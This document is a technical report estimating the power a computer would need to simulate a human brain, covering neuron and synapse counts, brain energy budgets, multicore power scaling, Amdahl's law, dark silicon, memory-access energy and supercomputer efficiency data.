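# Power Consumption of Parallel Computing and the Energy Needed to Simulate a Human Brain

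## The question and the quantities it depends on

Simulating a brain means computing how its nerve cells would behave from moment to moment. A living human brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. A computer would need far more, and published estimates of how much more differ by a factor of about a million. Electricity Forum's *Only 20 watts needed to power the human brain* repeats a magazine's figure of 10 to 20 megawatts (million watts) for a processor as smart as a brain. Zimmer's *You're a Dim Bulb* (2006) reports an estimate of one gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) from the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen. The physicist Lawrence Krauss gave an estimate above 10 terawatts (ten million megawatts) in a 2015 essay that Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) quotes and criticises.

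Krauss's figure is ten thousand times higher than Boahen's, even though Krauss wrote nine years later, when computers had become more efficient. Progress in hardware therefore does not explain the gap. The estimates differ mostly because people imagine the machine simulating different things at different speeds. Sandberg remarks that someone who picks a number of operations per second for the brain and then works out the energy needed can get "any answer you want".

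### Power, energy and speed

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. The energy a simulation needs is the total number of joules the machine uses to complete it, so a slow simulation can draw little power and still use a lot of energy.

Suppose a 10-kilowatt rack of servers needs 1,000 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. It will have used 10 million joules by the time it finishes. A 5-megawatt supercomputer that does the same job in one second draws 500 times the power but uses half the energy. (The brain gets through that second on 20 joules.) The ratio of computing time to the biological time simulated is the real-time factor, here 1,000 for the rack and 1 for the supercomputer, and it connects the two quantities:

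energy per simulated second = power × real-time factor × 1 second

A power figure is therefore of little use without a speed, because a simulation can draw less power if it runs more slowly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating the whole human brain, reports the platform's speed as seconds of computing per simulated second. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) illustrates the trade-off with networks of 1.5 billion neurons, each with 100 to 1,000 incoming connections. These ran on 100 to 1,000 graphics chips, partly because the connections had to fit in memory. The same paper reports that up to 5,000 connections per neuron are possible if the user can tolerate a slow run.

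Two units describe the machine. A core is a processing unit that executes its own stream of instructions. A laptop has perhaps ten, and the largest supercomputers have millions, although supercomputer lists also count the units inside graphics chips as cores. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, meaning additions, multiplications and similar steps on decimal numbers. It is the usual measure of computing speed, but it is incomplete because, as Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, arithmetic units sit idle if the machine cannot store the data or move it to them in time. He gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

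### What the machine has to compute

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly on branches called dendrites, and sends its own along a thin fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, where the arriving spike can release a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this effect depends on the synapse and changes with the synapse's history.

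A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse". A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses, so one spike produces thousands of synaptic events, and a simulator has to deliver and process them all. This report counts every arrival as a synaptic event, even though many arrivals in living tissue release no neurotransmitter.

The amount of computation each neuron requires depends on the model. A point neuron model treats the cell as a single electrical unit without branches, which adds up its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into many pieces and computes the voltage of each one separately. The modeller also chooses how closely to simulate the membrane's behaviour within a piece. According to figures that Sandberg cites, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the opening and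 closing of ion channels, take about ninety times as much arithmetic as Izhikevich's simplified model. If the modeller also splits each cell into a thousand compartments, simulating the same number of cells takes nearly a hundred thousand times as much arithmetic as using Izhikevich's model without compartments. This difference explains much of why careful estimates of the power needed vary so widely.

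### Counting neurons and synapses

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study that dissolved tissue from four male brains and counted stained cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. The study's mean was 86.1 billion and its standard deviation 8.1 billion, from which Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the true average. The only other such count he found, by a second group using the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion and an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers sex, age, brain weight and laboratory error, but finds no clear explanation for the difference.

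This hardly matters for an estimate in watts, since the two ends of the combined range differ by a factor of 1.6. The number of synapses is a bigger problem. A quick way to estimate it is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. Sandberg uses about 8,000 synapses per neuron, which gives roughly 7 × 10^14 synapses for 86 billion neurons. He also reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that starts from 10^15.

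This multiplication does not account for how greatly neurons differ. Most neurons outside the cerebral cortex are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Each receives only about four excitatory inputs, according to *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012). An average taken from the cortex does not apply to them.

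A sounder way to estimate the number of synapses is to multiply their density by the volume of tissue. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) lists 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, or 17,500 synapses per neuron. Its figures for surface area and thickness give a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres, so the neocortex alone has about 19 billion neurons and 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. A range of 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses seems fair for the whole brain.

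*On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because every synapse belongs to two cells. The halving is correct if the count per neuron includes both the synapses a cell receives and those it makes, but not for a figure such as Lennie's, which divides all synapses by all neurons.

### The brain's energy budget and its firing rate

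The 20-watt figure is calculated from the brain's glucose use. Lennie uses a median from earlier measurements of 77 milligrams a minute for a young adult, and burning that much glucose releases 20 joules a second. *The blood-brain barrier* gives 15 to 20 watts. A 12-watt figure is also in use, and one way to reach it is from the body's total energy use, about a fifth of which goes to the brain, as Raichle notes in *The restless brain*. A fifth of a modest resting metabolism of 1,300 kilocalories a day is between 12 and 13 watts, and a fifth of 2,000 kilocalories is 19 watts. The difference matters little here because estimates for the machine differ by a factor of a million. The brain's consumption is also steady. According to Raichle, demanding mental activity often raises it by less than 5%.

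Much of this energy goes into pumping ions. A neuron's pumps move sodium out and potassium in, and they work constantly because the membrane leaks. Each spike and each active synapse lets in more sodium, which the pumps must then remove. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy inside cells.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these energy uses for rodents and found that spikes used the most. Their estimate of the energy per spike relied on old measurements in the squid giant axon, where about four times as much sodium enters as the voltage change requires, because sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out. Later recordings from mammalian cortical neurons showed only 24% more sodium entering than required. When Howarth and colleagues recalculated the budget with the new value, spikes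 were no longer the largest item.

| Share of signalling energy, rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

These shares leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, which takes another 25 to 50% of the total. Other corrections would, like the revision, raise the synapses' share. Karbowski (2014) argues in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* that the early energy budgets assumed too low a chance of transmitter release, and *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the sacs that hold the transmitter. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it now seems fairly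 safe to say that synapses use more energy than spikes.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide energy use differently, into computation (combining signals) and communication (sending them). The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. So even in the brain, most of the power used to handle signals is spent moving them.

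The energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie calculated this limit for the human neocortex, which uses about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Ion pumps use half of that. They need 1.3 × 10^21 a minute to hold the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes and their effects. Spread over 19 billion neurons, this is about 340 million molecules per neuron per second. The pumping needed after one spike and its effects at thousands of synapses uses 2.2 billion. The average neuron can therefore fire 0.16 times per second, or once every six seconds.

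If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes per second, only one cortical neuron in 312 can send such a signal at any moment, and the others have to stay silent. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would take more energy than the entire brain normally uses.

Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second rose to 0.94 when he recalculated it with every uncertain value set to minimize the energy per spike. His budget also carried over the squid value. Replacing it with 24% cuts the energy per human spike by about a quarter and raises the sustainable rate to a little over 0.2. The change is small because more than half the energy of a human spike is used at the synapses it reaches. A higher probability of transmitter release would lower the rate again. A reasonable working range for the human cortex is 0.2 to 1 spike per second.

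Many calculations use higher firing rates. The rodent budgets use 4 spikes per second, and *Digital Twin Brain* describes test networks tuned to an average of 7.6. Rodent rates do not transfer well to humans because, according to Lennie, a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while human cortex burns glucose at a third of the rate. The number of synaptic events is the number of synapses times the firing rate, so using 4 spikes per second for humans overstates the simulator's workload by a factor of 4 to 20.

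### Simulation, emulation and AI of other kinds

In most of the supercomputing literature, a brain simulation is any run of a model made of neurons, including one with partly random wiring that reproduces only typical patterns of activity. A brain emulation has to reproduce what a particular brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires an emulation to match the brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. It gives the contrasting example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

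The diary model belongs to a further category, AI not modelled on the brain, which Sandberg calls *de novo* AI. Such a system performs mental tasks without simulating neurons, so its computing and energy requirements need not match the brain's. A computer sorts a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Carlsmith likewise asks how much computing is needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, and warns that the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

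Arguments about the brain's 20 watts often conflate three questions. The first is how much power a simulation would need at a given level of detail and speed, which is a matter of engineering and neuroscience. The second is whether anyone could supply that power, which depends on the available electricity and money. The answer differs between ten megawatts, an ordinary industrial load, and ten terawatts, which Krauss placed within a factor of two of humanity's total consumption. The third is whether either answer bears on AI that doesn't simulate a brain. Even a correct claim that an emulation needs an impossible amount of power could be irrelevant to such AI.

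The power question has to come first, and answering it starts with how a machine's power consumption grows as it gains cores and as chips are joined into a supercomputer. The next step is to choose a level of biological detail and estimate the power it requires, either by counting operations or by using the measured energy of simulated synaptic events. Existing simulations provide a check on both methods and on the published estimates. Only then does it make sense to project the figure into the future, compare it with the power someone could supply, and consider the implications for AI.

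## How power changes as cores are added to a chip

Doubling the number of cores on a chip can double the power it draws, leave it roughly unchanged or cut it by a third. The outcome depends on the new cores' speed and voltage, whether the chip grows to fit them, and how often they are active. Calculating any of these outcomes starts with the power a single core draws.

### Dynamic power and leakage

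A core consists of transistors, which are electrical switches, and the wires between them. When a transistor switches on, it charges the wires and the other transistors connected to it. Charging a capacitance C (how much charge a circuit holds per volt) to a voltage V takes CV² of energy from the supply, and all of this has turned into heat by the time the circuit discharges. A clock signal sets the pace. The dynamic power of a core, meaning the power it uses for switching, is

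P = aCV²f

where f is the clock frequency and a is the activity factor, the share of the core's capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle.

Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a high frequency usually requires a high voltage. Dynamic power is proportional to frequency and to the square of voltage, so the combined effect of changing both is roughly cubic, as Muralidhar, Borovica-Gajic and Buyya (2020) note in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*. Lowering both by 10% cuts dynamic power by 27%.

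The other main component is leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are supposed to be off. It flows whenever the core has power, even when the core is idle. Muralidhar and colleagues put leakage at 20 to 40% of a microprocessor's power budget.

### Adding identical cores

If a manufacturer puts n copies of the same core on a chip and runs them all at the original voltage and frequency, capacitance and leakage are both n times as large. Power is therefore proportional to the number of cores. Woo and Lee (2008), in *Extending Amdahl’s Law for Energy-Efficient Computing in the Many-Core Era*, give the example of 16 cores that draw 20 watts each, for a total of 320 watts, which could easily exceed the power budget of a single chip.

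Adding cores need not change the energy a job uses. If the work divides perfectly, 16 cores draw 16 times the power of one core but finish in a sixteenth of the time. In a brain simulation, adding identical cores would then lower the real-time factor and raise the power by the same ratio, so each simulated second would take as many joules as before.

### Spreading the same work over slower cores

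Suppose the user doesn't need the job to finish any sooner. Two cores can then share the work and each run at half the frequency. At half the frequency they can also run at a lower voltage, say 0.8 of the original. Their dynamic power is

2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.64

of what the single core drew. The two cores do the same amount of work per second for 36% less power. They take up twice the area of silicon, so the designer has paid for the saving in transistors.

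How far this can go depends on how far the voltage can drop. Ginosar (2011), in *Theoretical complexity analysis of many-cores on a single chip*, uses a rule of thumb that over a wide range of voltages, energy is proportional to the square of the voltage and computing time is inversely proportional to the voltage. If that held at every voltage, halving the frequency would allow half the voltage, and two cores would need only a quarter of the power that one core needs at full frequency. Real circuits have less room to lower the voltage, because the supply has to stay comfortably above the threshold at which a transistor turns on for the circuit to be fast and reliable. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives 0.5 to 2 volts as the range in use and about 0.2 volts as the limit. He adds that circuits running near or below the threshold may use a hundredth of the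 energy, but they are slow, so a machine would need many more of them to do the same work per second.

Leakage takes away much of the saving. Suppose it makes up 30% of the single core's power, and the leakage current stays the same when the voltage drops to 0.8 of its original value. The two slower cores then use 0.45 of the original power for switching (0.64 × 0.7) and 0.48 for leakage (2 × 0.8 × 0.3). The total is 0.93, a saving of 7%. If leakage makes up 40%, there is no saving. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because leakage current also falls with voltage, but leakage is still the reason designers work so hard to cut power to idle parts of a chip.

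### Dividing a fixed area into smaller cores

So far, each added core has increased the chip's total core area. A designer with a fixed area must instead choose between one large core and many small ones. The usual guide is Pollack's rule, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, by which a core's performance grows with the square root of its area. Pollack based the rule on successive processor designs. According to Woo and Lee, a new processor took up two to three times the area of its predecessor in the same manufacturing process but ran only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

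Under this rule, a core with a quarter of the area has half the performance, so four small cores have twice the performance of the large core they replace. To model power, Ginosar also assumes that a core's clock frequency is proportional to the square root of its area, that its capacitance is proportional to its area, and that cores of every size run at the same voltage. He leaves out leakage because dynamic power outgrows it in his model. With constants omitted, the model gives the following results for a chip of area A that has to execute W instructions.

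| Quantity | One core filling the chip | m equal cores | Ratio | Ratio for m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each core | √A | √(A/m) | 1/√m | 1/4 |
| Instructions per second, whole chip | √A | √(mA) | √m | 4 |
| Power, whole chip | A√A | A√(A/m) | 1/√m | 1/4 |
| Time for the job | W/√A | W/√(mA) | 1/√m | 1/4 |
| Energy for the job | AW | AW/m | 1/m | 1/16 |

Each of 16 cores has a sixteenth of the single large core's area and runs at a quarter of its frequency. Together they execute four times as many instructions per second. The chip's power falls to a quarter because the same total area of silicon switches a quarter as often. The chip therefore does the same work in a quarter of the time at a quarter of the power, which takes a sixteenth of the energy.

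The result that dividing a chip into smaller cores makes it both faster and cooler depends heavily on the assumption that smaller cores run at lower frequencies. Pollack's rule is about performance, and as Ginosar acknowledges, a large core can gain performance in ways other than running at a higher frequency, such as executing several instructions per cycle. If small and large cores run at similar frequencies, dividing the chip does not reduce its power.

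Ginosar himself later co-wrote a paper that uses a different relation. Yavits, Morad and Ginosar (2017), in *The Effect of Temperature on Amdahl Law in 3D Multicore Era*, rely on a study of Intel microprocessors in which a core's power grew with its performance to the power 1.75. Combined with Pollack's rule, this makes power proportional to area to the power 0.875. A large core then draws less power per square millimetre than a small one, partly because it devotes more of its area to memory, which switches less than logic does. Woo and Lee's assumption lies in between, with power simply proportional to the number of transistors. Applied to 16 cores, the three assumptions give very different powers:

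| Power of a core grows with | Chip power, 16 cores against 1 | Speed | Energy for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area to the power 1.5 (Ginosar) | 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Area (Woo and Lee) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Area to the power 0.875 (Yavits and colleagues) | 1.41 | 4 | 0.35 |

The exponent of 0.875 is the most reliable because it comes from real processors. With this exponent, dividing a chip into smaller cores raises its power slightly but cuts the energy for a parallel job by about two-thirds. The job also uses less energy under the other two assumptions.

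### Why communication limits the gain

The table for ideal cores leaves out the data that cores have to exchange. Ginosar accounts for messages to and from a scheduler, the part of the chip that hands out tasks, and for reads and writes to a memory that all the cores share. Either kind of message may have to cross the whole chip, a distance of √A, and the energy it uses is proportional to that distance. A memory access also passes through a network of switches, which adds a term of log m.

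The number of messages per second rises with the number of instructions per second, which is √(mA). Communication power therefore grows with the square root of the number of cores while computing power shrinks by the same factor. Adding up the terms and dividing by the number of instructions per second gives the energy per instruction:

energy per instruction = A/m + 2√A + log m

Only the first term, the energy of computing, falls as the chip gains cores. Sending a message across the chip uses the same energy whether the sending core is large or small.

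Ginosar illustrates the model with an area of one million in arbitrary units. The energy per instruction is about 1,002,000 units for one core and about 64,500 for 16 cores, a 15.5-fold improvement compared with 16-fold in the ideal model. With 500 cores, computing and communication each take 2,000 units and the improvement is 250-fold. With 16,384 cores it is only 483-fold, and it can never exceed about 500. Total power reaches its minimum near 500 cores and then rises. The constants are arbitrary, so a real chip would reach minimum power at some other number of cores, but the curve should have the same shape wherever messages must travel across the chip.

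### Adding the part of a program that cannot run in parallel

The calculations up to this point keep every core busy. Most programs have some steps that only one core can carry out, and during these the others have to wait. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the speed of a parallel machine. Let p be the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, and let the whole job take one unit of time on one core. On n cores it takes

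time = (1 − p) + p/n

The speedup is one divided by this time. If 1% of the work is serial, no number of cores can make the job run more than 100 times as fast.

Woo and Lee extended the law to power. They set the power of one busy core to 1 and let an idle core draw a fraction k of that. During the serial part, one core is busy and n − 1 are idle, so the chip draws 1 + (n − 1)k for a time of 1 − p. During the parallel part all the cores are busy, so it draws n for a time of p/n, which comes to an energy of p. Adding the two parts gives

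energy = 1 + (n − 1)k(1 − p)

and dividing energy by time gives the average power. When p is 1 the energy is also 1, so perfectly parallel work uses no more energy on many cores than on one. Any serial work makes the job more expensive, by an amount that keeps growing with the number of cores.

If a chip has 1,000 cores that each draw 30% of full power when idle, and 99% of a job can run in parallel, the job takes 0.01 + 0.00099 = 0.011 times as long as on a single core, a speedup of 91. It uses 1 + 999 × 0.3 × 0.01, or about 4, times as much energy, so the average power is 364 times as high. For 91% of the running time only one core is working, while the 999 idle cores draw as much power as 300 busy ones. Idle cores use three-quarters of the total energy. With 10,000 cores, the speedup increases only to 99, and the energy rises to 31 times that of a single core.

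Switching some cores off completely can therefore be worthwhile. For a chip with 32 cores and a program that is 90% parallel, Woo and Lee calculate that speed per joule is highest with 17 cores running and the other 15 shut down. They also consider a mixed design, with one large core for the serial steps and many small ones for the rest. Each small core uses a quarter of the power of the large one and runs at half the speed. On the same 90% parallel program, one large and seven small cores use about a third less energy than a single large core. Beyond a certain number of small cores, idle power cancels this saving too.

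Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, which makes it too pessimistic for brain simulation. People who get a bigger machine usually simulate more neurons, which adds parallel work but little serial work. If the parallel work grows a thousandfold along with the number of cores, and the serial work stays the same, 1,000 cores use only 0.3% more energy than one core would need for the larger job. The extra energy stays this small only if the steps that all the cores must wait for, such as exchanging spikes after each time step, stay short as the network grows.

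### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, manufacturers could improve a chip's computing performance without increasing its power consumption, using a method Robert Dennard described in 1974. When they shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same factor, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value. The energy for each switch, CV², therefore falls to 0.34 of its old value. The smaller transistor can run at 1.43 times the frequency, so its power is 0.34 × 1.43, or 0.49 of the old value. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so that area draws the same power as before.

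Manufacturers raised frequencies faster and lowered voltages more slowly than this recipe called for, according to Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*. The power density of processors therefore rose from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, and by the mid-2000s heat was limiting even high-end servers. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because cooling it would have been too awkward. From then on, manufacturers used the additional transistors to build more cores.

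By that time the recipe had stopped working, because the voltage could no longer fall with transistor size. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold voltage too, and leakage rises exponentially as the threshold drops. The scale of this exponential is the thermal voltage kT/q, the typical heat energy of an electron expressed in volts, which depends only on temperature and is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. At that temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases leakage at least tenfold, however small the transistor is. *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS* lists the thermal voltage among the reasons voltage scaling stopped (CMOS is the standard type of transistor circuit).

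With the voltage fixed, only the capacitance shrinks, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 times its previous value each generation instead of 0.34 times. A manufacturer who doubles the number of transistors and keeps the frequency the same now gets a chip that draws 1.4 times the power. If the cooling system cannot remove any more heat, only 70% of the transistors can run at full speed at once. After four generations, only 24% can. The rest is dark silicon, the part of a chip that must stay off or run slowly to stay within the heat limit. Some engineers use that name only for parts that are off and call the slowed parts dim silicon.

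### How much of a chip goes dark

In the best-known forecast, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much faster multicore chips could become between the 45-nanometre manufacturing process of the time and a future 8-nanometre one. Doubling performance with each of the five generations in that span would have made chips 32 times as fast.

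Their method combined three models. The first used data on 20 Intel and AMD processors to find the least power and the least area a core needs for a given performance. The second projected these results to later generations of chips, once with the industry's official roadmap and once with more cautious figures from Shekhar Borkar of Intel. The third estimated how fast a chip with a given set of cores would run twelve parallel test programs, whose parallel fractions ranged from 75% to 99.99%. For each generation, they added cores one at a time within limits of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the power and area of four Intel cores at 45 nanometres. They stopped when the chip ran out of power or area, or when doubling the number of cores would have added less than 10% to its speed, and counted any unused area as dark.

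Under the official roadmap, 21% of the chip was dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres, and the average speedup over the five generations was 7.9 times. The cautious figures, which the paper describes as closer to recent history, gave a speedup of 3.7 times.

Lu (2017), in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*, objects that this forecast conflated the physical limits of semiconductors with Amdahl's law, and that parallel computing was therefore declared dead too early. Lu worked for an AI company, NovuMind, and had an interest in parallel chips, but the objection has substance because a region counts as dark whether the chip cannot power it or the program cannot use more cores.

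Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the two causes separately. When they kept the 125-watt limit and raised the parallel fraction to 99%, most programs reached a speedup of only about 15, so power alone held the chip back. When they left the programs unchanged and allowed up to 500 watts, eight of the twelve still did not exceed a speedup of 10. They concluded that lack of parallelism was the main cause of dark silicon for those eight. They also tested ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into vast numbers of independent pieces, and found that the best design at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and left only 8% of the chip dark.

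The ray-tracing result is more relevant to brain simulation, since a network of neurons also splits into a great many pieces. The forecast that over half the chip would go dark applies to ordinary programs. For highly parallel programs, power still limits the speed, but a designer can use nearly all of the silicon by making the cores small and slow. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) went further, arguing in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that leaving cores off is a poor choice in any case.

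In 2014 Markov still expected the effect to leave 99% of a chip unpowered before long. Muralidhar and colleagues show that manufacturers instead shifted towards circuits specialised for graphics, AI and other tasks, while frequencies and core counts levelled off in general-purpose processors. Pedram and colleagues estimate that specialised circuits are 10 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors for some applications. These circuits are idle most of the time, which suits a chip that cannot power everything at once.

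Server processors have continued to gain cores, and their power limits have risen too. AMD's EPYC 9965, from 2024, has 192 cores and a limit of 500 watts, or 2.6 watts per core. The fastest four-core Intel chip in the 2011 forecast had a limit of 130 watts, or about 32 watts per core. Power per chip has risen about fourfold, while the number of cores has risen 48-fold. Better transistors and lower frequencies each account for part of the drop in power per core.

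Stacking layers of silicon does not get around the heat limit, because the inner layers are harder to cool. Yavits and colleagues simulated four layers of cores with a layer of memory on top. On fully parallel work, the stack reached 95 °C, the most the memory could tolerate, while drawing less than 30 watts. An ordinary high-end processor can draw several times that much power.

### The energy of moving data

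A processor uses much of its energy to fetch numbers rather than calculate with them, as Horowitz (2014) pointed out in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. Pedram, Horowitz and colleagues give figures for a 45-nanometre chip.

| Operation on a 64-bit number | Energy in picojoules | Relative to one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from a set of 16 registers inside the core | 0.34 | 0.07 |
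| Addition | 5 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 4 |
| Reading from a small on-chip memory (4,000 numbers) | 26 | 5 |
| Reading from a larger on-chip memory (32,000 numbers) | 47 | 9 |
| Reading from main memory (DRAM) | 2,560 | 512 |

Reading a number from main memory, which sits on separate chips, takes as much energy as 128 multiplications. The gap is wider for shorter numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a main-memory access takes as much energy as about a thousand multiplications, because using fewer bits reduces the energy of arithmetic much faster than the energy of memory access.

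Accessing a larger memory takes more energy mainly because its wires are longer. Pedram and colleagues estimate that the energy per access grows roughly with the square root of the memory's size. Nearly all of the energy used to read from main memory goes into locating the bit and carrying it to the core, and very little is needed to store it. A more recent paper, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), lists 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules) for storing one bit in DRAM. The 45-nanometre figure for reading from main memory works out at 40 picojoules per bit, which is 4,000 times as much.

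In a 2012 talk reported by EEJournal (2012), Borkar said that a future supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would have to use no more than about 20 picojoules per operation. At the 45-nanometre figure, one read from main memory would use as much energy as this target allows for 128 operations.

Adding cores does not reduce the energy needed for each memory access. Fetching a number once and using it many times does save energy. Multiplying two large matrices is ideal for this, because a core can load a small block of each matrix into its own memory and do many multiplications before it needs the next block. Pedram and colleagues calculate that on-chip memory has to satisfy more than 99% of all requests, or main memory will dominate the memory system's energy use.

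Spiking networks are much less convenient because each spike that arrives at a simulated synapse requires the strength of that particular synapse. A cortical neuron probably fires once a second or less, so the machine will not need the same strength again for about a second of biological time, and by then it will have fetched the strengths of a great many other synapses. There are also far too many synapses to store in on-chip memory, unless the machine has an enormous number of chips.

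If each synaptic event required one 64-bit read from main memory, one multiplication and one addition, the read would use 2,560 picojoules and the arithmetic 25, based on the 45-nanometre figures. Moving data would therefore take 99% of the energy. Simulators can reduce this by storing all the synapses of one neuron side by side, so that a single access fetches several, and by using fewer bits for each. Even if these methods cut the energy of the reads to a tenth, the reads would still use ten times as much energy as the arithmetic.

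## How power grows when chips are joined into a supercomputer

A supercomputer links thousands of chips in separate cabinets through a network so that they can work on one problem. Enlarging it could raise its power consumption faster than its performance, because a larger machine needs more network equipment, its messages travel farther and its processors may wait longer for one another. Two public rankings give a good idea of how large these effects are. The TOP500 has listed the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. The companion Green500 ranks the same machines by gigaflops per watt, the billions of floating-point operations per second they deliver for each watt they draw. Both measure performance with HPL (High Performance Linpack), a program that solves a huge set of linear equations.

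### One design at six sizes

Comparing most machines on these lists shows little about the effect of size because they differ in so many other ways. Several European sites, however, have installed the same design, which uses XH3000 cabinets from the French manufacturer Bull, Nvidia's GH200 chips, and the same type of network. Each GH200 joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor. The six machines below range from KAIROS in Toulouse, with 64 of these chips, to JUPITER Booster in Jülich, with about 23,500. JEDI and JETI are smaller systems that Jülich installed before JUPITER.

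| Machine | Cores | Petaflops | Power (kW) | Gigaflops per watt, full speed | Gigaflops per watt, slower run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 13,056 | 3.05 | 46 | 66.0 | 73.3 |
| JEDI | 19,584 | 4.50 | 67 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Levante extension | 35,904 | 6.75 | 110 | 61.5 | 69.4 |
| ROMEO-2025 | 47,328 | 9.86 | 160 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| JETI | 391,680 | 83.14 | 1,311 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| JUPITER Booster | 4,801,344 | 1,000 | 15,794 | 63.3 | none listed |

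The last two columns need explaining, because the Green500 lists KAIROS at 73.28 gigaflops per watt, while its listed performance divided by its listed power gives only 66. The Green500 table takes performance and power from a full-speed run but efficiency from a slower, "optimized" run that Toulouse also submitted. According to the TOP500 entry for KAIROS, the machine reached 2.45 petaflops on 33.46 kilowatts in the optimized run. It was 20% slower than at full speed but used 28% less power, the kind of trade that a lower clock frequency and voltage make possible.

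This affects the estimate of how power grows with size. If power is proportional to performance raised to some exponent, an exponent of 1 means that doubling the performance doubles the power. Comparing the Green500 figure for KAIROS with JUPITER's 63.3 gives an exponent of 1.025. But TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists no slower run, so that comparison sets a machine tuned for efficiency against one running at full speed. At full speed, JUPITER has 328 times the performance of KAIROS and draws 342 times the power, which makes the exponent

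ln 342 / ln 328 = 1.007

The slower runs show a larger effect of size. Between KAIROS and JETI, efficiency falls by 7% while performance rises 28-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.022. With an exponent between 1.007 and 1.025, a machine with a thousand times the performance would need 5 to 19% more power than proportional scaling predicts. That excess is negligible for estimates that differ by a factor of a million, so power can be treated as proportional to performance.

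TOP500 (2026) notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly with size among technologically identical systems. But size can't be the only cause, because the Levante extension in Hamburg has three-quarters as many cores as ROMEO and is still slightly less efficient in both kinds of run. Long cables don't explain the difference, since the whole extension fits into a single rack, according to DKRZ (2025), the centre that operates it. Levante may be less efficient because it makes poorer use of its chips. It reached 81% of its theoretical peak speed, compared with 89% for KAIROS, by the figures in TOP500's *Levante GPU extension*.

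Differences between sites can be much larger than this. Brazil's Santos Dumont has the same design as ROMEO and is about 1.4 times as large, but TOP500 (2025) lists it at only 45.8 gigaflops per watt. JUPITER even became more efficient as it grew. Heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* reports that the machine's performance rose from 793 to 1,000 petaflops and its efficiency by 4.5% between June and November 2025, after engineers added modules and tuned the system.

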